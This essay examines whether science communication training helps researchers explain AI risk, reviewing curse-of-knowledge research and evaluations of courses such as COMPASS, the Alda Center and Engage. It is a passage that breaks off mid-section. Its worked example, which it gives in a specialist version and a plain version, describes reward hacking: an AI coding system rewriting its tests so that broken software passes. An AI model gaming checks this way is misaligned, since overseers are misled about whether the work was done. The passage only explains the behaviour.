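# Can technical experts be taught to explain AI risk to the public?

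## What does a good explainer do, and why do experts find it hard?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence systems through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Most of the people who understand it in detail are researchers and engineers, who discuss it in technical language. Legislators, journalists, company directors and voters also have to make decisions about it, but few of them will ever read a machine-learning paper. They depend on explainers, people who use speech, writing or video to make a technical subject understandable to those without training in it.

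Researchers in other sciences faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. Universities and scientific societies offer science communication training, which includes any course, workshop or fellowship meant to make researchers better at addressing non-specialists. Whether such training could teach an AI researcher to explain AI risk depends a good deal on what explaining involves, because it takes several skills. A person might learn in an afternoon to avoid specialist words and still misjudge what strangers know years later.

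### The parts of the craft

*Teaching Science Students to Communicate*, a set of classroom exercises by Mercer-Mapstone and Kuchel from the University of Queensland, is based on a list of twelve communication skills. The two researchers gathered skills recommended in writing on science, communication, science communication and education, then had experts from those fields revise and approve the list. Six of the skills have exercises: choosing and understanding an audience, allowing for what that audience already knows, using suitable language, separating essential facts from inessential ones, allowing for the social and political setting, and using devices such as analogy and diagrams. The other six concern the purpose of the communication, the choice of medium, storytelling, engagement, dialogue and the theory of the field. *Establishing a Baseline of Science Communication Skills* (Shivni,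 Cline and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version with thirteen elements, sorted under who, why, what and how.

Both lists are based on agreement among experts, which is a reasonable way to decide what to teach but is not evidence that any particular item helps an audience.

For explaining, the lists reduce to a few tasks, and judging what the audience knows and cares about is the one the others depend on. Mercer-Mapstone and Kuchel warn students against the phrase "general audience" because it could include both a five-year-old boy and a mid-career businessman. Their worksheet makes students specify the audience's age, science education, career stage, politics, religion and location. Knowledge and concern are separate, since a farmer and a pension-fund manager may know equally little about machine learning but want to hear about quite different consequences of it.

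The explainer next has to choose what to leave out. Experts often resist this because each omission looks to them like a small mistake. They can choose sensibly only if they know what the explanation is for. They can cut a qualification that would matter only to a reviewer, but they have to keep any that would change what the listener does.

Using plain words is the most obvious part of explaining well. Jargon is words that specialists use but the intended audience rarely meets, and some of it has an exact everyday equivalent. Mercer-Mapstone and Kuchel give the examples of "lacrimation" for crying and "sessile" for not moving. They also quote a sentence from the journal *Nature* about utilising "the caprine model", which means that the scientists studied goats. They blame such writing on two beliefs: that jargon sounds professional, and that accuracy requires it. The words in these examples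 are easy to replace, but plenty of technical terms have no one-word translation, so the expert has to explain the idea with a sentence or an example, or leave it out.

Good explainers rely heavily on examples and analogies. In one of the Queensland exercises, students explain each of three difficult concepts to three different audiences by analogy, metaphor or simile. The exercise quickly shows that a comparison works only for people who know the thing the concept is being compared to. An analogy also suggests similarities the explainer never intended, so part of the skill is saying where the likeness stops.

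Narrative is an account of particular people or agents and of events linked by cause and time, rather than a list of facts or a general argument. Delivery covers voice, pace, gesture and the handling of slides. Mercer-Mapstone and Kuchel treat delivery as one of several elements of style, but a hesitant speaker can ruin a well-prepared talk.

The twelve jobs don't include stating uncertainty correctly. Removing every "probably" makes an explanation easier to follow but less true, while keeping them all in their original places may leave the listener unable to tell an established finding from a guess. This omission may not matter much in an undergraduate course on settled biology, but it matters far more for AI, where specialists disagree about the size of the danger.

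### Knowing, doing and having an effect

People can know what makes an explanation good without being able to give one, and an explanation can look good without helping anyone understand more. Evaluations of training often measure just one of knowledge, performance or audience understanding, and report it as though it were another.

Many researchers already know the basic advice about explaining. Ritchie, Rossiter and colleagues (2022), in *How do STEM graduate students perceive science communication?*, asked 161 graduate students in science and engineering to define science communication in their own words. Knowing one's audience came up in 73% of the answers and clear language in 22%. Half of the students also named the general public as their audience, a label that Mercer-Mapstone and Kuchel tell beginners to avoid. The students were volunteers and gave definitions rather than talks, so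 the figures are weak evidence of how well any of them explain. But they suggest a course that teaches researchers to say "know your audience" teaches most of them nothing new.

Finding out what people do when they explain something requires looking at their work. Shivni and colleagues examined the plans and finished projects of students on an environmental science course who had had very little communication training. They looked for the thirteen elements and found several, especially those the assignment instructions had asked for. This is a reason to read evaluations of training with care. If a course tells trainees to include an analogy and their next piece of work has one, this shows that they followed an instruction, but not that they would use an analogy unprompted six months later. That would require transfer, which is the use of a trained skill on a task the course did not practise.

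Explaining a subject well also takes more than knowing it. Shivni and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kulgemeyer, who tested older secondary-school pupils on explaining science. Pupils with more experience of communicating were better at judging what an audience needed than pupils who knew a lot of science but had little such experience.

A good explainer also has an effect on the audience, and the only good evidence of that effect comes from the audience. The skills table in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Foundational Skills for Science Communication* has questions for communicators to answer: what would happen if the effort succeeded, and what signal or measurement would show that it had? Few speakers could answer on the spot. One fair signal that an explanation worked is that listeners can apply the idea to a case the speaker never mentioned, whereas applause is a poor signal.

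A trainee's confidence can be a misleading sign of skill. Self-efficacy, a trainee's own belief that he or she can do a task, is easy to measure with a form at the end of the day. *Integrating communication skills into undergraduate science degrees* reports that when Mercer-Mapstone and Kuchel tried out their activities in three disciplines, 95% of the students felt that their skills had improved and 94% felt more confident. The pair also marked student work and interviewed teaching staff, which many evaluators do not do. But the two percentages describe how students felt about their ability, which they may overestimate or underestimate.

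### Explaining and persuading

An explanation succeeds when the listener understands the claim, the reasons for it and what would count against it, even if they then reject the claim. Persuasion aims to get the listener to believe or do something, and it can succeed with hardly any understanding, as in advertising.

Lists of communication skills tend to mix explaining with persuading. Among the objectives that Shivni and colleagues take from earlier research, increasing knowledge is clearly a goal of explaining, while reframing an issue and imparting shared values are closer to persuading. Showing warmth, showing competence and listening can serve either. Students also blur the line. One student surveyed by Ritchie and colleagues wanted scientists to share truths "in a manner that will be accepted and believed". The difference matters a great deal on a disputed subject, where listeners can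 understand the evidence and still reject the conclusion. Listeners may also leave a talk on AI more worried than they arrived but still be unable to say how the harm would come about. A trainer who wants to know whether researchers have learned to explain therefore has to test what listeners understood, and count the talk as a success even if a listener follows every step and remains unconvinced.

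The techniques still overlap, because every analogy has a tone. An explainer who picks an analogy for its clarity usually sets a mood too.

### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know. It affects how well experts judge their audience, which the rest of explaining depends on, and it has a longer experimental record than anything else in this area. The name comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), who credit the phrase to their colleague Robin Hogarth. Psychologists had already shown that people cannot set aside what they know. The three economists wanted to find out whether people could do so with money at stake, with feedback, or in a market that punished mistakes.

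They began by showing 51 business students reports on eight real companies, with figures up to 1979, and asking for a forecast of each company's earnings in 1980. A second set of students then read the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in, and had to estimate the average forecast of the first group. Ideally they would have ignored the extra figure. The size of their failure to do so is easy to express. Let *F* be the average forecast of the people who did not know, *T* the true figure, and *G* the informed person's guess at *F*. Then

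*G* = *wT* + (1 − *w*)*F*, so that *w* = (*G* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

A *w* of 0 means the informed person has completely ignored the private knowledge, and a *w* of 1 means they assume everybody else knows it too. Suppose the uninformed students forecast $3.00 a share on average and the true figure was $4.00. An informed student who guesses that their average forecast was $3.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

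Two groups of nine students made their guesses while trading an asset that paid out *F*, so anyone who overestimated the first group's forecast would pay too much for the asset. Another 32 students worked alone and earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen of them also learned the right answer after every guess. The students who worked alone showed the bias, and those with feedback did no better overall than those without, coming closer on some companies and further off on others. Trading cut the bias by about half, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Another 31 students made the same guesses without ever seeing the 1980 figures, and their guesses were scattered evenly around the correct value, which indicates that the bias came from the extra knowledge and not from the difficulty of the task.

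One of the eight companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the error might arise. It had earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and the report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cost it about 30 cents that year and should cost less in the next. The company went on to earn $3.66. The remark about the acquisition looks like an obvious hint to readers who know this, but others would see it as one detail among dozens. Camerer and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but teachers will recognise the experience of pointing out the decisive clue to a class that still misses it.

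Trading helped when feedback did not, and much of the improvement came from the better judges having more influence. The less biased traders seemed to know who they were and made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which pulled prices towards the right value. A lecture has no similar mechanism to correct a speaker who overestimates what the audience knows. Camerer and colleagues add that the curse of knowledge makes expertise hard to pass on and also hides the need to do so, because experts believe that others already share it.

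The experiment is limited as evidence about explaining because nobody in it explained anything. The feedback condition had only thirteen people and eight guesses, and learning how far off one was about a chemicals firm does not help much with the next company. The result is evidence against the idea that a few corrections cure the bias, but it does not show whether years of practice would.

The best-known demonstration has weaker support. For her Stanford doctoral dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, Newton (1990) had people tap the rhythm of a familiar song for a partner, who tried to name it. The technology site Gizmodo reports that about fifty students took part, and that tappers expected their partners to name the song about half the time, but the partners did so about 3% of the time. The usual interpretation is that tappers hear the tune in their heads and cannot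 imagine the taps without it. A published replication is hard to find, and the task is extreme. Tapping removes the melody and allows no questions, whereas someone explaining a mechanism can watch faces and try again. The study shows that a sender may have no idea how little is getting through, but the size of the gap may not be the same in talks and articles.

Pamela Hinds reported in 1999 that people with more expertise at a task were worse than people with a middling amount at predicting how long novices would need for it. The experts guessed too low, and prompts intended to correct them made little difference. In 2000, the education researchers Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger found that high-school mathematics teachers expected pupils to find an equation in symbols easier than the same problem told as a story, but pupils did better with the stories. Nathan and Koedinger called this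 pattern the "expert blind spot". Even daily contact with learners does not guarantee an accurate picture of them. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366* (Montemayor, Bossart and colleagues, 2025), a guide to teaching medical physics, describes how Eric Mazur gave his physics students at Harvard a test of basic concepts in mechanics. The poor results shocked him, and he rebuilt his teaching around them.

Telling experts about the problem does not seem to solve it. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, cite studies in which explicit warnings did not reduce the bias. They also cite studies in which instructions to concentrate on the other person's perspective failed, as did rewards and penalties in accounting decisions.

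Their own experiments suggest a reason. In the first of the four, 131 students answered forty trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other people would know each one without studying it. They went through the whole set three times. A separate group of 100 people had already supplied the true percentages. As the students learned the answers, their average estimate drifted further from the truth, and they became worse at telling the hard questions from the easy ones. The second problem is worse for an explainer, because a speaker who cannot tell which step is hard will slow down in the wrong places, while slowing down throughout can make up for overrating an audience evenly. Both declines were modest, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation after three passes.

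Tullis and Feder found that the students had lost information about how hard the questions would be for others. Before you learn an answer, your own struggle with the question is a decent clue that others will struggle too. Afterwards every question feels answerable, and you have nothing to replace that clue. Their results contradict the common theory that people lean too heavily on their own knowledge and fail to suppress it. Over the three rounds the students relied on their own experience less and less, and when the experimenters reduced that reliance further, the estimates did not improve.

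If that is right, it explains why warnings fail and suggests a different remedy. Experts who try to forget what they know are still guessing at what their audience understands, but they can get fresh evidence by asking five members of that audience what they think a term means. Montemayor and colleagues describe how physics teachers do this: students answer a few open questions on the reading before class, and the instructor looks through the answers and spends class time on whatever went wrong. The instructor learns what this particular audience misunderstands, whereas people in the market experiment learned only how far off they had been about the previous company.

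It also exposes a weakness in some training exercises. In the Queensland version of speed dating, one science student explains a concept for two minutes while another plays a retired business consultant or a ten-year-old and notes words that person might not understand. But the listener is also a science student, with the same knowledge and presumably the same difficulty judging what other people don't know. The exercise may give good practice in noticing jargon, but it doesn't show students what a real ten-year-old or business consultant would understand.

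### One idea explained twice

Reward hacking makes a fair test piece, since it comes up constantly in discussions of AI risk and sounds like something to do with computer crime. The term refers to an AI system scoring well by a route that its designers did not intend. A specialist might put it like this:

> Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits misspecification in a proxy reward, attaining high return without satisfying the intended objective. In agentic coding environments, for instance, the policy may special-case or overwrite unit tests. The gap tends to widen with optimisation pressure, and naive penalties can select for less detectable exploits.

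Every sentence of that is defensible. The second version is for a member of a hospital's governing board, someone at home with budgets and targets who has never written a line of code:

> A company wants an AI system that repairs faulty software. Nobody has time to inspect every repair, so the engineers write an automatic check. During training, each repair that passes the check earns a point, and the training process makes whatever earned points more likely next time. The system can pass by fixing the fault, but it can also pass by rewriting the check to accept anything. If it does that, its score rises and the software stays broken. Engineers call this reward hacking, and they have seen it happen in practice. Similarly, a hospital with a target for waiting times can improve its figures by starting the clock late. The people who do that know they are gaming the target, but the AI system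 need not have any wish to cheat, because training simply strengthened whatever earned points. Engineers disagree about how much harm reward hacking could do as systems become more capable.

The explainer considered the audience first, and most of the other choices followed from that. The hospital comparison and the angle were both chosen to suit board members, who regularly have to judge whether figures mean what they appear to mean. Farmers would need a different comparison.

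Putting the explanation into plain words meant deciding whether to replace, drop or keep each technical term. A board member will take "policy" to mean a document, but a machine-learning researcher uses it for the rule by which a system picks its actions. The second version leaves that idea out. "Proxy reward" became an automatic check that earns a point. "Misspecification" has no replacement, since the reader can see what is wrong with the check. "Reward hacking" stayed, but it comes after the idea is explained, so that the reader knows what it means and will recognise it in a newspaper.

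The specialist's example, overwriting unit tests, shows the curse of knowledge. It probably seemed accessible to the specialist, but a reader who needs an example of reward hacking is unlikely to know that a unit test is a small automatic check on a piece of software. The second version builds the whole explanation around the same example, told as a story in which the company wants something, the engineers take a shortcut, and the score rises while the software stays broken.

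This version leaves out the specialist's last sentence, so it loses the point that penalising the behaviour can produce versions of it that are harder to detect. A board member deciding whether to trust a supplier's test scores can do without that point, but a regulator deciding whether a developer has fixed the problem would need it put back, probably in place of the hospital example.

The analogy could mislead, so the writer states where it stops applying. Managers who start the clock late are deceiving someone, and a reader who assumed the same of the system would conclude that it had a motive. Writing that the system "lies to its makers" would have made the passage livelier, but it would have crossed into persuasion. The specialist's hedges ("may", "tends to", "can") are accurate but attached to every claim alike. The rewrite moves the uncertainty into two closing sentences, one on what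 engineers have observed and one on what they dispute.

Delivery matters little in writing, but someone reading the passage aloud would need to pause before the sentence about rewriting the check, because the whole idea depends on it. The second version is also about three times as long as the first, which is normal when a writer can't count on the reader to fill in the steps. Testing whether it works would mean giving it to a few board members and asking each for another example, perhaps from tax or recruitment. A reader who can give one has understood the idea, but readers may say the passage was very clear without having understood it.

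## What do training programmes teach, and what do their trainees report?

Science communication courses differ most in what trainees do and how long the training lasts. Some trainees write and rewrite a message, while others play theatre games, sit in front of a camera or talk to families in a museum. Besley, Dudo and colleagues (2016) interviewed 24 trainers in the United States and Canada for *Qualitative Interviews With Science Communication Trainers About Communication Objectives and Goals*. Most of them ran courses lasting from half a day to a week or more. A few programmes last a year.

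### What trainees do

Message distillation means reducing a subject to the few points that one audience needs. COMPASS, an American non-profit, teaches it with a worksheet called the Message Box. According to the Rita Allen Foundation's *Expanding the Reach of the COMPASS Message Box*, COMPASS has coached scientists since 1999 and has used the worksheet to prepare thousands of them.

Under the instructions in COMPASS's *The Message Box*, a scientist first picks a single audience and finds out what it cares about. Someone preparing to meet a policymaker, for instance, would want to know whether that person answers to voters or to a legislative mandate. The scientist then fills in five sections, in any order. A researcher who wanted to explain reward hacking to a hospital's governing board might fill them in like this:

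| Section | What the scientist writes there | Possible entry for a hospital board |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The broad topic, in a few words | Testing AI software |
| Problem | The part of the topic the scientist works on | An AI system can score well on a test without doing the job |
| So What? | Why this audience should care | The hospital may buy software because of its test scores |
| Solutions | What could be done, preferably by this audience | Ask the supplier whether the system could have tampered with the test |
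| Benefits | Who gains, and how | Staff and patients get software that works |

First drafts of a Message Box usually contain too much detail, so the scientist keeps cutting until each section holds a few clear sentences, then tries the message on someone else. Each audience needs its own box, and COMPASS, like Mercer-Mapstone and Kuchel, advises against writing one for the "general public".

The exercise makes experts choose what to leave out and connect the rest to something the audience already worries about. But the finished box doesn't include an explanation of how a system can score well without doing the job, which took up most of the passage for the hospital board. It has no section for uncertainty either. COMPASS also tells scientists to ask what they hope the audience will do, which is as much about persuasion as explanation. That question suits a fisheries scientist with a policy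 to recommend better than an AI researcher whose colleagues disagree about the size of the danger.

The Alan Alda Center for Communicating Science, at Stony Brook University in New York, builds its courses around improvisation. Alda, an actor, had interviewed scientists on television for years and thought that theatre games might help them as they had helped him. The center's five-day residential bootcamp takes about 32 researchers at a time, from graduate students to senior professors, who apply for a place and pay tuition. In one warm-up, two people repeatedly count to three, taking alternate numbers, then replace "two" with a clap and "three" with a stamp. Whenever they slip up, they both shout "Ta dah!" The trainers want people who avoid unscripted talks to discover that they can survive a mistake. In other games, trainees watch a partner closely and respond to what the partner does.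 *Applied improvisation training for diverse undergraduate researchers develops their science communication skills* describes a similar curriculum for undergraduates on ten-week summer research programmes.

It makes sense to practise watching the listener, given the curse of knowledge. But the counting and clapping games involve no technical subject, so a trainee could become very good at them and still skip the hard step when explaining machine learning.

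Trainees at the bootcamp spend about half of each day on improvisation. For the rest, they work in groups of about eight, where they practise describing their work to different audiences, act out meetings with policymakers and give interviews in the university's television studio. An interview is harder than a prepared talk in one respect, because the interviewer picks the questions and the trainee has to get from each one back to the main point.

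Portal to the Public, a programme led by the Pacific Science Center in Seattle, trains scientists to engage the public in person. According to *Impacts of a comprehensive public engagement training and support program* (Stylinski, Storksdieck and colleagues, 2018), the scientists discuss their own "expert blind spot", practise questions that start a conversation, and build a hands-on tabletop activity from their research. They then run the activity at public events as part of the training. More than 750 scientists had taken part by 2017, most of them graduate students or recent PhDs. Museum visitors can walk away when they lose interest, which a fellow trainee can't politely do, but they may be an easier audience than a sceptical legislator because they chose to spend the day at a museum.

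Fellowships spread training over months, and a few newer ones prepare people to write or speak about AI. Stanifer, Delidow and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a Faculty Fellows Program in Science Communication*, studied a year-long programme at the University of Kentucky for university staff and teachers interested in environmental health. The fellows attended seven workshops on introducing their work, telling stories, answering questions and preparing a presentation. In two of the workshops, they gave short talks on camera and watched the recordings as a group. They could also get individual coaching and attend a half-day COMPASS workshop, and the organisers encouraged each fellow to do at least one real piece of communication, such as a podcast.

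### What trainers aim for

In slides on the training field, Dudo and Besley (2023) distinguish tactics, objectives and goals. A tactic is something the scientist does, such as telling a story or choosing a picture. An objective is the change the tactic is meant to produce in the audience, such as new knowledge or a belief that the scientist is honest. A goal is what the scientist wants the audience to do as a result, such as support a policy.

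Trainers mostly teach tactics. Besley and colleagues interviewed trainers, who talked about being brief and clear, knowing the audience, posture and tone of voice, and storytelling. Almost all left scientists to set their own goals. "I'm giving them skills that they can use no matter what their goal is," one said. They spent little time helping scientists work out which changes in the audience would serve those goals. The one objective they consistently emphasised was increasing the audience's knowledge, though some never discussed it because they assumed it was why scientists had come. They were less sure that scientists would want to build trust, which could seem too close to persuasion. Most did not make exciting the audience an explicit aim, and one thought that was best left to entertainers.

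Besley and colleagues regard this as a weakness. Knowledge only modestly influences people's attitudes to scientific issues, so a scientist who wants to change policy may learn to speak clearly and still get no closer to that goal. The criticism has less force when the goal is for listeners to understand. It still applies to deciding what to cut, because that depends on the purpose of the explanation.

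Few trainers who aim to increase knowledge check whether audiences end up knowing more. Dudo, Besley and Yuan (2020), in *Science Communication Training in North America*, interviewed 32 trainers and found that programmes rarely carried out robust evaluations. Instead, programmes usually ask trainees to fill in a form rating the course, their own competence and their comfort with a public audience. Programmes also tend to help scientists refine a message but leave them to find their own chances to deliver it, so trainers may never see former trainees address the audience the course was for.

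### What trainees say about themselves

The courses do well on trainees' satisfaction and confidence. Thirty people enrolled in the Kentucky fellowship, 25 finished it and 22 supplied follow-up data. Fellows rated their satisfaction with sessions at seven out of ten or higher in almost every case. Stanifer and colleagues also measured self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own ability, at the start, middle and end of the year, on a scale from 8 to 32. The average for speaking to lay audiences rose from 22.7 to 26.1, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Attitudes, such as enjoying presentations and feeling calm during them, were fairly positive at the start and did not change significantly.

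The self-efficacy score is a doubtful measure of the ability to explain. Fellows' scores for speaking to colleagues in their own department rose slightly more than their scores for speaking to outsiders, from 23.6 to 27.3, although those colleagues need the least explanation. That looks more like a general rise in confidence than a new ability to address outsiders. The score also includes a question about whether fellows had time to communicate, which doesn't measure how well they do it.

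The Kentucky evaluation and the Alda Center's evaluation of its 2016 to 2018 bootcamps were both before-and-after studies, which compare trainees before and after training without an untrained comparison group. In the Alda Center's evaluation, 49 of 101 eligible scientists completed both surveys. Their average answers rose on nine of ten questions about the value of communication, their own skills and their wish for more opportunities. The exception was a question about whether they felt able to explain why scientific research is relevant, which is close to the skill COMPASS teaches with "So What?"

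The bootcamp evaluators also measured five general traits: empathy, humility, optimism, self-esteem and confidence as a leader. Only confidence as a leader rose significantly, from 5.39 to 5.60 on a seven-point scale. When five traits are tested, at least one result that strong would occur by chance roughly one time in seven, and the evaluators called the figures exploratory.

The evaluators found a more striking change in the written answers. Before the course, nine of the 49 trainees mentioned the audience when asked what they hoped to gain. Afterwards, 33 mentioned it when asked what had been most valuable. This may reflect a shift of attention from self to audience, as the evaluators concluded, but the two questions were different, and the trainees had just spent five days with instructors who kept telling them to think about the audience. The graduate students surveyed by Ritchie and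 colleagues could already recite that advice.

Portal to the Public has the most favourable figures. Stylinski and colleagues surveyed former trainees in 2016, and 299 people started the questionnaire. Ninety per cent of those who answered the question said the quality of their public engagement had improved since the training, 10% said it was the same, and nobody said it was worse. On average, respondents gave themselves 4.4 out of 5 for explaining their work to non-experts. The researchers estimate that 30–40% of the programme's scientists responded, and treat the results as a best case because enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

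*Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (Arling, Burgman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 804 early-career particle physicists in Europe, 382 of whom chose to answer extra questions about communication. Of those who answered, 55% had never had formal communication training. Among the 167 who had been trained and described their training, 85% found it useful. They most often named adapting to the audience's level as the most useful thing they had learned, followed closely by building a storyline. Arling and colleagues warn that this group is too small to be truly representative. The trainees had also taken many different kinds of courses, so the 85% can't be credited to any particular method.

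### Why the ratings cannot settle whether skill improved

Dudo, Besley and Yuan describe trainees as mostly self-selecting, so they are not typical researchers. The Kentucky fellows, for example, had to apply with a short video about their interest in the programme, which meant they were all already willing to talk to a camera. People keen enough to apply might well have spent the year giving talks and improving without the course. Separating the effect of the teaching from that of their keenness would require a comparison with similar people who did not take it.

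Evaluators lose more people at follow-up. Eight of the 30 Kentucky fellows are missing from the final figures, as are about half of the eligible bootcamp participants. Stanifer and colleagues found no significant differences in age, education or earlier training between the missing fellows and the rest, but with only seven people in that group they could easily have overlooked one. They also did not measure how well anyone explained things.

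People who have put effort into a course also have a reason to believe that it worked. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported testing a study-skills programme for university students. Afterwards, participants remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on a waiting list showed no such bias. Remembering a lower starting point made the participants seem to have improved, but the programme had no effect on their grades. Stylinski and colleagues asked the scientists in their study to make the same kind of comparison from memory, on average about two years after the training.

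Asking trainees to rate themselves before and after a course avoids relying on memory, but the course can change the standard they use. A physicist might give herself five out of seven before she knows how much her listeners miss. After a good course, she might explain far better and still give herself a five, or even a four. Researchers call this response-shift bias. Self-ratings can therefore understate improvement as well as overstate it, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score can't correct them.

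Even an honest trainee has little evidence of how much the training helped. Like the tappers in Newton's experiment, she may badly misjudge how much her audience understands, and she can't see how well the same audience would have understood her without the training. Most of the comments she receives on a course come from trainers and other scientists. Stanifer and colleagues list this among the limitations of the Kentucky programme and recommend that future fellows hear from lay people in the region. Talking to museum visitors is closer to a real test, but a visitor who nods and walks away hasn't told the scientist which part was confusing. A few research teams have compared trainees' ratings with those of an audience, which is a much better check.

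### What the ratings can show

Trainees can report how many talks they have given more reliably than how good the talks were. Scientists trained through Portal to the Public reported an average of 4.3 events at their partner museum or university and another 4.1 elsewhere in the roughly two years since training. Just over half (53%) said they engaged with the public more often than before, and 7% said less often. The programme expected them to take part in events and supplied the venue, so the course itself may explain only part of the increase. The events elsewhere are better evidence of willingness, since scientists had to find or accept those invitations without the same support.

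In Kentucky, 55% of the fellows who responded reported a media article or event during follow-up. One fellow started a science festival, held in ice cream shops and breweries, that was still running five years later. Stanifer and colleagues give no comparable figure for the year before the fellowship, so it is unclear how much of this activity was new.

Opportunity seems to matter at least as much as enthusiasm. Arling and colleagues found that 84% of the young physicists wanted to engage with the public, but only 59% were doing so. Among those who weren't, more than 60% said they didn't know where to start. A course that ends with a scheduled public event addresses that problem directly, whether or not it improves their skill.

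Confidence has some value of its own. Stylinski and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists who expected engagement to be easy, and felt capable of it, were more willing to do it and reported doing more of it. More than 40% of the particle physicists did not feel adequately qualified for outreach, most often because they lacked professional training. Some of them may already explain things well, and a course could encourage them to take part without teaching them much. It could equally produce researchers who feel ready but whom listeners still can't follow, which would be a poor result on a subject as disputed as AI risk. Among the Portal to the Public scientists, at least, 83% answered eight or higher on a ten-point scale when asked whether they planned to keep improving.

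## Do audiences notice a difference after training?

Very few evaluators of science communication training have asked members of the intended audience to score trainees' talks or writing from before and after a course, and the results conflict. At two American universities, trainees' talks scored higher after training. At a third, the University of Connecticut, researchers also recorded similar students who had not taken the course, and those students improved almost as much as the trainees.

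### The Connecticut experiment

Rubega, Burgio and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training*, tested a 15-week course that ran every autumn from 2016 to 2018. Its three teachers were unusually well qualified. Margaret Rubega, an ornithologist who often speaks to the press, had taught science communication for a decade. The other two were former newspaper reporters, one of them a Pulitzer Prize winner. Each year they taught about ten graduate students in science and engineering and a few undergraduates in journalism.

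The first four weeks covered theory and exercises, including how to use COMPASS's Message Box, analogies and narrative, and how to remove jargon. Students spent the other eleven weeks practicing. Each science student gave two 20-minute interviews to a journalism student, who wrote a 500-word news story from each. The class then watched the recording, read the story and worked out where the reporter had gone wrong and why. The scientists could see from the mistakes in the story exactly what they had failed to get across, which is feedback most courses lack. Rubega and colleagues put the total work at about 75 hours per student.

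The team matched each of the 29 trainees who finished with a control, an untrained graduate student who volunteered for pay and was tested at the same times. Each pair was matched on gender and on whether English was their first language, and 18 pairs also came from the same department. The team matched years of graduate study and earlier communication training as closely as the pool of volunteers allowed.

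At the start and end of the semester, trainees and controls went to a university studio and had up to three minutes to answer the question "How does the scientific process work?" They knew the question at least a week before the first recording and knew they would answer it again. The class never practised it, so the training could help only if trainees applied skills they had learned on other tasks. Any science student should be able to answer the question, and it avoids subjects such as climate change, where viewers might rate the speaker's opinion instead of the explanation.

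Between 400 and 700 undergraduates a semester rated the videos for credit in an introductory communication course. Each watched one randomly assigned video, so nobody could compare a speaker's two attempts. They then rated their agreement with 16 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Six statements were about clarity (such as whether the talk was easy to follow), six were about engagement (such as whether the speaker had kept the viewer's attention), and four were about credibility. After the team threw out careless and incomplete answers, every video had at least eight raters and most had ten or more.

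The trainees' scores rose by about a fifth to a quarter of a point, and the controls' scores rose by nearly as much. On average, the trainees' advantage was less than a fifth of a point, too little to distinguish from zero. A more conventional analysis, which tested the 16 statements one at a time, found no significant difference on any of them. The controls, who did not take the course, may have improved because they had spent another semester as scientists or because a question is easier the second time. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

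The teachers had expected something quite different. All three would have said that most of their trainees had improved significantly. The trainees of 2017 and 2018 also thought well of themselves, as these median scores out of seven show:

| Quality | Trainees rating themselves | Audience rating the trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.60 | 4.76 |
| Engagement | 5.37 | 3.40 |
| Credibility | 5.95 | 4.30 |

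Each gap is several times larger than the improvement over the semester. The comparison is loose, though, because trainees and the audience answered different questions, and trainees used a ten-point scale that the team converted afterwards. Trainees also answered anonymously, so nobody could compare a trainee's self-rating with the marks for his or her video. One of the three engagement questions asked whether trainees valued the opinions of public audiences, which a speaker can do without being engaging.

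The raters also disagreed with one another. Marks for a single video varied as much as marks between videos. Some raters gave low marks to the speaker with the highest median score, and some gave high marks to the speaker with the lowest. When asked whether the speaker had used confusing terms, raters gave every answer from 2 to 7. They were students of similar age and education at one university, and a public meeting would have a much more varied audience.

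Rubega and colleagues conclude that even a narrow audience does not agree on what good communication is. That may be so, but each viewer saw only one speaker, and one student's 4 may mean the same as another's 6. The statistical model allowed for generous and harsh raters, but with only one video per viewer, it could not distinguish a generous rater from one who liked the talk. Asking each viewer to rank several speakers would show how much of the disagreement comes from different opinions of the speakers and how much from different uses of the scale.

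### Two courses after which raters saw improvement

Graduate students at the University of Washington founded Engage, a ten-week course taught by its former students. The class meets for three hours a week and includes improvisation and guest speakers. Each student finishes by giving a public talk of 20 to 30 minutes at Town Hall Seattle, a cultural centre.

The evaluation covered 14 students who took Engage in 2015. On the first day, each gave a two-minute description of their research as if speaking to President Obama. They received the same assignment again in the second week and gave the new version in the sixth, after covering most of the course. Seventeen reviewers scored the recordings. Each watched five videos without knowing which were from the first day, and no reviewer saw both videos of the same student.

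The reviewers scored five skills on a four-step scale from "needs a lot of work" to "excellent as is". The average rose by at least a full step on four of them: considering the audience, distilling the message, explaining why it matters and telling a story. A full step is the difference between a talk that needs a little work and one that is pretty good already. The students' apparent self-confidence rose by less.

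The students' ratings of themselves also rose, but on three of those four skills they scored their later videos lower than the reviewers did. The Connecticut trainees rated themselves higher than the audience did. One possible reason is that the Connecticut trainees rated their abilities in general, while the Engage students watched their own recordings before scoring them, which probably makes it harder to overrate a talk.

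In the University of Missouri's shorter course, graduate students attended four two-hour workshops and worked on a three-minute talk. Rodgers and colleagues published the evaluation in 2018 as *Decoding Science*. According to Feedstuffs, a farming trade publication, a representative panel of the public rated the talks as significantly improved after training and found the speakers' later presentations more credible. This is a press account, and "significantly" may mean only that the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. It supports the claim that the panel noticed a change, but not any estimate of how large the change was.

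The Missouri panel has an advantage over the Connecticut undergraduates and most of the Washington reviewers because it was chosen to resemble the general public. But its members appear to have watched both of a student's talks. A viewer who sees both versions may guess which came later and rate it higher, which is why the Engage evaluators did not show both to the same viewer.

### How an untrained group can remove a gain

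Engage had no untrained comparison group, and Rubega and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had combined audience ratings with rigorous controls. Adding a control group can change how a result should be interpreted.

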